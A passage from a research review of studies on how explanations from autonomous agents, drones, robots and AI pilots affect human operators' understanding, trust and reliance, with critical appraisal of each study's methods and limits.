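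The participants had played StarCraft for 50 to 100 hours and had firm expectations. After a few failures, some called the agent terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others attributed human feelings to it, such as being "scared of the big enemies". Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no person would fail that way. This is a serious problem for faithful explanations, since the true cause of a learned system's mistake may sound absurd, and a false explanation that sounds more human could easily be more convincing.

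To correct these ideas, the researchers showed contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour and had participants read explanations aloud and reflect on them. Afterwards, participants understood the agent better, scored higher and chose better moments to use it. Some moved their own soldiers to draw enemies away from the area that triggered the fault. Before the explanations, the agent's help had not significantly improved their performance.

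Of the programme's studies covered here, this one gives the best evidence that explanations can improve reliance. But participants played without the explanations first, so practice may account for part of the gain. They also had close coaching. The most important limit is that the planted faults followed short rules about things players already notice, and no such rule may describe a real detector's weakness. An earlier version of the task failed because nobody could explain a sophisticated agent to a non-expert in about an hour. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, less capable agent may sometimes make a better partner.

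The StarCraft task resembles a commander's decision about whether to send a drone on a mission. In both, the person can study past behaviour at leisure before choosing when to delegate. The task is a poor guide to supervising a drone in flight, when the person receives the explanation while watching the video and answering the radio. The games also leave out camera systems that misidentify real objects, a common source of error in vehicles.

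### Underwater vehicles and failing robots

Underwater vehicles are out of sight and send little data, so operators often have to infer what the vehicles are doing. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) tested a chat program that answers operators' questions. The 21 participants, who all worked with software for such vehicles, watched three recorded missions in which an operator asked, for instance, why the vehicle was spiralling upwards.

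One group of seven people saw every likely reason in detail: the vehicle might be getting a GPS fix to improve its survey data, or it might be moving to its safe depth of five metres. A second group saw the same reasons in a few words, and the third saw only the most likely reason, in detail. Each reason had a confidence rating of high, medium or low.

The short list did best when people rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the explanations had helped them understand what the vehicle was doing. It averaged 6.1, compared with 5.6 for the detailed list and 5.2 for the single reason. These experts already knew why a vehicle needs a GPS fix, so the extra detail probably wasted their time. The single reason made the program seem inconsistent in one mission, when new data changed which reason was most likely. People with a list had already seen both possibilities.

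The experiment measured whether people felt they understood but didn't check whether they were right. The statistical tests also seem to treat each person's ratings of three videos as independent results, which makes the differences look more certain than groups of seven can support. The reasons came from an expert who had talked through recorded missions. This method works for any vehicle, including one with a learned controller, but the expert may be wrong about why the vehicle acted as it did.

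Asking a narrower question can also keep an explanation short. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found that answers to "why did you do this and not that?" were significantly shorter than answers to a plain "why?", because they need to cover only the difference between the two actions.

Later work at Heriot-Watt University did test understanding. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) analysed 238 sets of responses from members of the public who watched a simulated inspection robot fail. Participants chose the likely cause of the failure, read an explanation and chose again. Their answers improved when the explanation mentioned the circumstances, such as low power, but not when it only described the robot's actions.

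When the explanation recounted how the robot set out, slowed and stopped, but left out the circumstances, people became significantly more confident. Their answers became slightly less accurate, though the drop was not statistically significant. A detailed story can apparently make people feel that they understand a failure when they don't know its cause.

The helpful explanations nearly stated the answer, since anyone told that the robot was low on power can easily pick "low battery". The experiment therefore shows that people can use a correct diagnosis, but not that they would notice a wrong one. Explanations written by a language model are likely to contain wrong details. Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, trained small language models to explain the recorded states of simulated boats and underwater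 vehicles. In the best model's explanations of what caused a vehicle's behaviour, about 12 per cent of the places, states and decisions mentioned did not match the input data.

### Explanations from several drones at once

The underwater chat program gives explanations only when the operator asks a question. During a fast mission, the operator may not know that there is anything to ask, so a display for several drones has to show some explanations unprompted. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested such a display for search and rescue. For example, when a drone detected mist, a message beside its symbol on the map reported that it was flying lower and slower. A larger box could add the reason, the planned changes and camera frames.

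Seventy-eight online workers each watched one of five recordings of about 90 seconds. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. When two drones reacted to events at the same time, 64 per cent of the workers who saw short messages understood both, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw the detailed boxes. With so few people per recording, the difference could be due to chance. The paper also reports that only 25 per cent of the detailed group noticed one drone switch from searching to tracking, which is hard to reconcile with the 48 per cent who understood both.

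Participants' comments support the idea that they had too much to take in. Their most common complaint was that things happened too fast. About four in five workers checked the drone's video, or wanted to, when only one drone reported an event, but only about one in five looked at both videos when two did. Workload ratings were also higher in these recordings.

People often believed false explanations. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it. Workers correctly understood only 23 per cent of what was going on, compared with 62.5 per cent in a recording where a drone correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experienced people also believed there was a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations had worsened automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's decisions without question. But every recording included explanations,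 so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better without them.

In an early test of the display, 83 per cent of the students couldn't understand or check all the simultaneous events. The designers therefore limited the detailed box to decisions a drone made with low confidence. That works only if the drone is rarely confident and wrong. In one recording, a drone reported mist with high confidence when there was none, so the display left out the camera frames that might have revealed the mistake.

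A simple blinking request for manual control on the display worked well when a drone failed to return home and needed a person to land it. Six of the seven experienced people noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. They didn't have to judge the drone's reasoning, because the message stated what they needed to do.

### A chatbot against a dashboard

Operators who have more time could ask questions about an explanation instead of just reading it. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 people who had some experience of AI. They reviewed alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones, such as fake signals. The software doesn't fly the drone, so the results are more relevant to checking alerts after an incident than to supervising a flight.

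All participants judged the same 20 alerts. The software had got 14 right and six wrong. One group saw only the software's verdict. A second had a dashboard of charts showing which measurements had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The third could ask a language model about the same analyses. Participants answered once before using their tool and again afterward.

| Result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
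|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Changed a wrong first answer when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70 per cent of the time. The chatbot group scored almost exactly the same, so their own judgment added almost nothing. The dashboard group scored slightly higher, and people who saw only the verdict scored lower.

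The first two rows also give a rough idea of how often people accepted right verdicts and rejected wrong ones. If each alert had two possible answers, the reliance formula can be rearranged as

$$a=\frac{\text{accuracy}+\text{agreement}-(1-p)}{2p}$$

where *a* is the rate of accepting right verdicts and *p*, the share of verdicts that were right, is 0.7. This gives about 76 per cent for people who saw only the verdict and 93 per cent for both groups with explanations. The rate of rejecting wrong verdicts then comes to about 30 per cent without explanations, 30 per cent with the dashboard and 20 per cent with the chatbot. On this estimate, both tools greatly reduced underreliance, but the chatbot also made people worse at catching errors. The table's last row is harsher on the dashboard because it counts only people whose first answer was right.

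People rated the chatbot slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness, understanding and trust. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that people accepted the chatbot's fluent answers more easily than charts they had to inspect themselves. They suggest making users check a claim against a chart before confirming it, but they haven't tested this. Their statistical tests compare all three groups together, so it is unclear whether the chatbot was reliably worse than the dashboard.

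### Who should make a moral decision

Some explanations are meant to help a person decide whether to take a decision away from a machine. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested such explanations with 72 people who supervised a simulated firefighting robot. It had to make choices such as whether to send firefighters into a burning building to rescue an injured person. The robot scored the moral sensitivity of each choice from 0 to 6, using formulas fitted to ratings from 54 people. It passed the most sensitive choices to its supervisor and kept the rest, but the supervisor could take over any of those.

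One group saw only the score and basic facts. Another also saw a chart of how much each feature, such as the temperature, contributed to the score. The third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions, especially highly sensitive ones, while the chart made little difference. Ratings of trust in the robot didn't differ reliably between the groups, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

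The chart accurately showed how the robot had reached its score. Verhagen had written the consequences by hand before the experiment, so they had nothing to do with the robot's reasoning. Yet they had more effect than the chart, probably because a supervisor deciding whether to step in needs to know what is at stake more than how a formula works.

Taking back more decisions isn't necessarily better. Verhagen held that a person should decide when the score was above 4.2, because people in the survey became uncomfortable with machines deciding past that point. This standard is reasonable, but it is based on opinion rather than on whether people make better choices. Most participants rescued every victim whichever explanation they saw.

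Each participant worked with two versions of the robot, one that passed about 71 per cent of decisions to the supervisor and one that passed about 19 per cent. Verhagen scored human control as the lowest of several measures, such as involvement, understanding of the robot and sense of responsibility. The score averaged 51 out of 100 with the first version and 47 with the second, a small but statistically reliable difference. The type of explanation had no reliable effect on the score. With the second version, people took back only 27 per cent of the decisions that Verhagen thought they should have. A designer who wants people to make the most sensitive decisions should therefore have the robot pass those decisions to them, instead of relying on an explanation to make someone intervene.

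### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

The table compares what people felt with what they could do. A dash means that the study gives no useful comparison.

| Study | Satisfaction or trust | Prediction or understanding | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues, tank game | – | Better descriptions with both explanations, but erratic predictions | – |
| Druce and colleagues | Some people rejected correct explanations | Improved after coaching | Better choices of when to use the agent |
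| Chiyah Garcia and colleagues | No reliable difference | Short list best, by people's own ratings | – |
| Robb and colleagues | Trust highest with circumstances and history | Improved only when circumstances were included | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Chatbot slightly ahead | Chatbot slightly ahead, by people's own ratings | More right verdicts accepted, but the chatbot group caught the fewest errors |
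| Verhagen, moral decisions | No reliable difference in trust | – | More decisions taken back after seeing consequences |

Satisfaction and understanding went together in the robot-failure study, where every explanation was true and the best ones contained the answer. They diverged when people had to notice that the system was wrong, which required work such as checking a chart or accepting an odd-sounding cause. An explanation that spared participants this work could be pleasant to use and still leave the error uncorrected.

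Letting people choose their favourite type of explanation wouldn't necessarily solve this. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability*, found that types of explanation differed in how people ranked them and in how often people followed wrong advice. Some participants strongly preferred types that most others didn't. The researchers recommend personalised explanations, but a designer would have to adapt them to each person's mistakes as well as their preferences.

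In a small trial in Verhagen's thesis, people liked a system that seemed to do worse than joystick control. A ground robot suggested three places to go next, showed its reasons and drove to the one the person chose. Four people searched a mock building with this system and also by driving a robot with a joystick. They praised the suggestions and found the joystick frustrating. They crashed less with the suggestions, but found a median of only 33 per cent of the victims, compared with 75 per cent with the joystick. Two of the four hardly used the chart that explained the suggestions, so they were probably praising the automatic driving.

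Another 26 people, who only watched videos of the two systems, had the opposite preference. They rated the joystick as easier to use and less work, perhaps because they never had to steer with it. The studies of underwater vehicles, failing robots and drone swarms also relied on recordings, so people might rate those explanations differently if they ran the mission themselves.

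## Surveys, interviews and field trials

Researchers have asked soldiers, seafarers and remote drivers what they would need before accepting an unmanned vehicle. In most of these studies, participants asked for explanations, along with reliability, ease of use and the chance to try the vehicle first. Field trials can show whether people behave differently when they get these things.

### What soldiers ask for

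Van Bossuyt, Mesmer and Weger (2019), in *Autonomous systems adoption challenges and requirements management solutions*, planned a study of the attitudes that stop US forces from adopting autonomous systems. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's 2020 announcement, *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says*, reports that the team interviewed 47 active-duty military students, mostly with open-ended questions about their opinions of these systems, and sorted the answers into categories. The announcement singled out transparency as the critical factor.

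A later article by Weger and Matsuyama, apparently based on the same 47 interviews, has a different emphasis. Its abstract lists ease of use and reliability as the significant factors, whatever the level of automation, and doesn't mention transparency. Some of the difference may come from how researchers sort the answers, since an officer's wish to "know what it's going to do" could count as a request for transparency or for reliability. The interviews are good evidence that ease of use, reliability and transparency all matter to military users, but weak evidence that transparency matters most.

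Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who work for the US Army centre that develops armaments, asked soldiers more specific questions about robots and autonomous weapons. For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, they surveyed soldiers after field exercises and online. Eighty-eight people wrote free-text answers about lethal autonomous weapons, and 140 rated statements about battlefield robots. The soldiers worried mainly about the same things as with any other equipment, such as breakdowns, battery life, weight and bad weather. For AI weapons, they also wanted accurate target identification, an emergency stop, and a system that could show its status, its conclusions and how it had reached them.

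Soldiers who make command decisions wanted direct experience of the weapon in varied and difficult conditions more than anything else. They next wanted the opinions of other soldiers who had used it. They also asked for its success and failure rates on similar missions. Mezzacappa and colleagues recommend giving them test results from independent evaluators. Most of this is evidence about how well the weapon works, which an army can supply without explaining any of its decisions.

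The answers about accuracy are harder to reconcile. In free-text answers, soldiers wanted the system to tell friend from foe correctly at least 90 per cent of the time, and some wanted 100 per cent. In two smaller questionnaires, with 22 and 10 respondents, the average confidence rating at which soldiers would act on an AI's output was 70 to 80 per cent. If such ratings are accurate, an identification made with 75 per cent confidence is wrong one time in four. The smaller questionnaires also covered steps before firing, when a mistake does less harm, so the soldiers may not have contradicted themselves. Mezzacappa and colleagues want future surveys to ask about particular weapons that soldiers have used, so that the answers are less speculative.

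### What vehicle operators ask for

The conflict between autonomy and control is especially clear in underwater vehicles. For *Trust your MUM*, Schmitz and Braun (2025) interviewed 21 potential operators of a large autonomous submarine that a German-led group is developing, partly for work under Arctic ice. The interviewees wanted to understand the vehicle in general and to trace particular decisions. One imagined a daily briefing from the vehicle that would start with "I am the MUM, this is my plan of today" and then cover the weather and why the mission should succeed. They also wanted backup systems, a manufacturer with a good reputation and proof from tests. One interviewee said that a mistake once a week would be enough to shatter trust.

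Many also wanted to be able to intervene at any time, which is impossible when the vehicle is under ice and out of contact. One pointed out that anyone who insists on constant control should keep using vehicles on a cable. Another wanted an emergency stop and the ability to intervene at all times, yet described sending the vehicle out of range and accepting that he couldn't call it back. He still felt in control because he had decided to send it. An explanation before the dive could inform that decision, but a stop button wouldn't work once the vehicle was out of range.

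Remote operators of driverless road vehicles usually have a working link, and they ask mostly for information about the situation. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which operators needed to know why the vehicle had asked for help, what the road looked like and what the software suggested doing. In one study, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five incidents. They missed an all-round view and were unsure when the truck could drive itself again. Participants in another study complained of too much information. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), nine experts imagined helping a stranded vehicle and chose what its operator should see at each step. People can easily ask for more information in such an exercise than they could read during a real incident.

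Small interview studies are better at finding needs than at ranking them. Suppose that one operator in ten has a particular need, such as a warning when the sonar is unreliable. In a random sample of 21 operators, the chance that at least one has it is

$$1-0.9^{21}\approx0.89$$

With nine operators, the chance is 0.61. But if two of the 21 mention the need, the true share could be between about 1 and 30 per cent. Volunteers also aren't a random sample, since people who agree to discuss an autonomous submarine are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are.

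Researchers can learn more by testing what operators know while they work. In *FleetScape* (2026), six expert drone pilots supervised simulated fleets on a three-dimensional map. The researchers paused the session to ask questions such as how many drones had stopped because of a lost GPS signal or a near collision. They also asked the pilots to rate their own awareness. Comparing the answers with the ratings can reveal a pilot who feels well informed but has lost track of a drone. Six pilots are enough to expose problems with a display but too few to establish how many drones one person can safely supervise.

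### The Marine ground-vehicle trial

*This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a master's thesis by a US Marine officer, argued that troops mistrust autonomous systems because they can't understand the AI and because the machines are too complex and expensive to train with every day. A computer game might help with both problems. Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in a study also titled *This is my robot*, with 40 infantry Marines, from lance corporals to sergeants, at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina.

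Each Marine first steered a virtual version of a small ground robot. Nineteen believed their play was teaching the robot how to behave. The other 21 used the game to learn the abilities and limits of an off-the-shelf robot. All then chose whether the real robot should work autonomously or by remote control.

In the live task, the robot crossed a courtyard, inspected a cardboard box and searched a building before a team of Marines went in. Meanwhile, the participant counted blocks on a computer screen to simulate a squad leader's other duties. A second screen showed the view from the robot's camera, and glasses recorded how often the participant looked at that screen. Afterward, the participant filled out a questionnaire about trust.

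A hidden researcher drove the supposedly autonomous robot, imitating each Marine's style of play for the first group and following a fixed script for the second. The researchers told anyone who chose remote control that it wasn't working, so 19 of the 40 Marines got a mode they hadn't wanted.

| Measure | Marines who "trained" the robot | Marines who learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode | 12 of 19 (63%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
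| Average glances at the robot's camera | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Average trust score, out of 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences in how well the Marines did the counting task. The only reliable difference was that the first group spent about 28 per cent longer in the game. Yurkovich and colleagues took this as a sign that people invest more in a robot they train themselves, but the first group's version of the game may have been slower.

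Bad weather cut the trial short, so the effect of training on the Marines' choices is very uncertain. Training may have made them anywhere from 10 percentage points less likely to 50 points more likely to choose autonomy. The trust scores are more informative. They are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 0.3, so a large gain in reported trust is unlikely.

The analysis of glances left out anyone who looked at only one of the two screens. These may have been the most informative cases, because a Marine who never checked the camera was relying on the robot completely, and one who watched only the camera was hardly relying on the robot at all.

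The researchers also lacked the resources to show the first group a replay of what the robot had supposedly learned. Those Marines had put work into a robot without seeing the result, so they had little reason to trust it more. Both groups practised with the game and neither received explanations, so the trial compares two kinds of practice. A third group, given a briefing on how the robot makes decisions instead of playing the game, would have allowed a comparison between experience and explanation.

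### What experience can and can't teach

Experience has an advantage over explanation because the operator sees what the vehicle really does, but rare conditions are rare in training too. Suppose a delivery drone fails on one flight in five at dusk and almost never by day. An operator who supervises 30 flights, two of them at dusk, has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent chance of never seeing it fail at dusk. She will probably finish her training with too much trust in it. Instructors can correct this by staging failures or telling her about the problem, so the best training would probably combine practice with explanation.

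Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, followed trust over a much longer period, reviewing about 200 hours of tests of a small aeroplane that could fly with or without a pilot on board. In cruise, the autopilot held its path more precisely than the test pilot did, and the crew's trust slowly rose. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disconnects the autopilot, and the crew demanded even more of the system on landing. The trust gained in cruise therefore didn't fully carry over to riskier phases of flight.

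Some of the pilots' choices had little to do with the system's reliability. They sometimes took over on the ground because the autopilot taxied too gently. An observer who counted only takeovers would have mistaken this impatience for distrust. In other tests, which shook the aircraft to measure its stability, pilots accepted stronger movements when they were flying themselves. They already knew that the autopilot had finer control and was therefore better suited to these tests, so more explanation might not have changed their minds.

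The trust figures come from three engineers and two pilots, who estimated them afterwards from videos and flight data. They relied partly on hand positions and disconnections, so it isn't surprising that the trust curves match the pilots' behaviour. Five of the seven authors work for Ribbit, which built the autopilot, and the crew had run the original tests. People who have spent years on an aircraft can describe how their attitude to it changed, but people new to it might respond very differently. The system used tuned control laws, so the study provides little evidence about trust in learned controllers.

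### Learned pilots in fighter aircraft

The best-known flights with learned controllers come from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019. The programme trained its software for dogfighting, or close combat between aircraft, in simulators before flying it on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, counted 12 flight tests by this and a related programme in December 2022. In 2023 the software flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A during these dogfights but never needed to switch the software off, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

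The safety pilots didn't take over, which is good evidence that the software stayed within the limits of the test. It is much weaker evidence that they trusted it, because a safety pilot's job is to leave the controls alone until something goes wrong. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials were pleased with the software but wouldn't disclose how often it won, so outsiders can't judge how much trust it deserved.

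The programme studied trust more directly in other flights. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes two-seat L-29 training jets with sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses. The aim was to learn whether a pilot would leave the dogfight to the software and concentrate on managing the wider battle. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports that the programme also assessed trust from eye movements and how pilots used the software's display.

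Heart rate, glances and takeovers can be recorded without interrupting a pilot mid-fight for a questionnaire, but they are hard to interpret. A racing heart may come from a hard turn, and a pilot who stops checking the software may have calibrated trust or far too much of it. To tell which, researchers have to compare each glance or takeover with how well the software was flying at that moment. DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* programme aims both to calibrate trust and to increase it, although these aims can conflict.

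The software seems to have explained little to the pilots. Public accounts describe what researchers measured in the pilots and give no sign that the software offered reasons for its manoeuvres. In Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human–AI Trust*, a contractor that modelled the pilots' trust still treats how best to show them the software's state and intentions as an open question. Anything on the display would have had to be very brief, because a dogfight leaves little time for reading.

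Later flights on the X-62A tested a different way to make software acceptable. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports September 2024 tests of a program that enforces safety limits by blending the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller when needed to keep the aircraft safe. A human was flying, and in some tests deliberately tried to break the limits. The program passed all 14 tests. It could supervise a learned controller in the same way, and a pilot who trusts the limits has less need to understand every manoeuvre inside them. Still, 14 passes out of 14 are compatible with a failure rate of almost one in five, assuming the tests were independent and equally hard.

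Two accounts of other AI-piloted flights cover how the software flew, but don't address whether explanations would help a pilot supervise it. SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight* mentions that the Swedish company Saab announced the first test flights of its AI pilot, Centaur, in June 2025. *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, a post on MiGFlug's company blog, describes an X-62A flight in early 2026 in which the missile was simulated, despite the title.

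### Explanations before and after missions

Operators have much more time for explanations on the ground. In *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) propose spreading explanations over training, the pre-mission briefing, the mission and the debriefing. They expect operators who learn how a system works beforehand to need less explanation on the screen later.

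One example is software that helps the US Air Force defend against small drones. It ranks possible responses and can act by itself under certain conditions. The existing display doesn't show why a response is unavailable, and operators who don't know the conditions for automatic action can find it confusing. The new version would list the permitted responses to each drone, the rule of engagement that allows or forbids them, and how the permissions will change as the drone moves.

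A briefing could cover most of this in advance. Suppose the software may jam any drone that comes within 500 metres of a fuel depot without an operator's approval. An operator who knows the rule needs to see only the drone's distance from the depot during the attack. Afterwards, she can replay the moment when the jamming began and check that it followed the rule. Barber and colleagues describe a plan for testing their approach but report no results. Their example is also easy, because rules of engagement are already in words. A briefing on a learned detector would have to rely on test results and any weaknesses engineers had found.

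A debriefing is useful only if it covers causes. *Why did the Robot do That?* gives an example of a robot's spoken report after a trip through an office building: "I traveled 26 meters and took 152 seconds on the 7th floor." That is about 17 centimetres a second, and the report doesn't explain why the robot was so slow. In the laboratory, participants who heard a similar history of a robot's actions, without the circumstances, became more confident about why it had failed but no more accurate.

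Yurkovich and colleagues suggest a debriefing after an exercise in which the Marine also teaches the robot by commenting on what it did well or badly. The software would use the comments to improve, then demonstrate its new behaviour in the game for the Marine to approve or reject. A demonstration is easier to follow than an explanation of a neural network, but it covers only the situations in the game, so a Marine could approve a robot that crosses the virtual courtyard perfectly but has learned to behave dangerously on stairs.

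Debriefings also depend on operators being frank about their own mistakes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines drone swarms for emergency services, asks whether their logs are meant for debugging, training, incident review or evidence, and whether data about operators could be used to judge their fitness for the job. Designers especially need to hear from an operator who ignored a warning because she didn't understand it. She may keep quiet if the recording could also be used to dismiss her, so an organisation should decide before the first mission who can use it.
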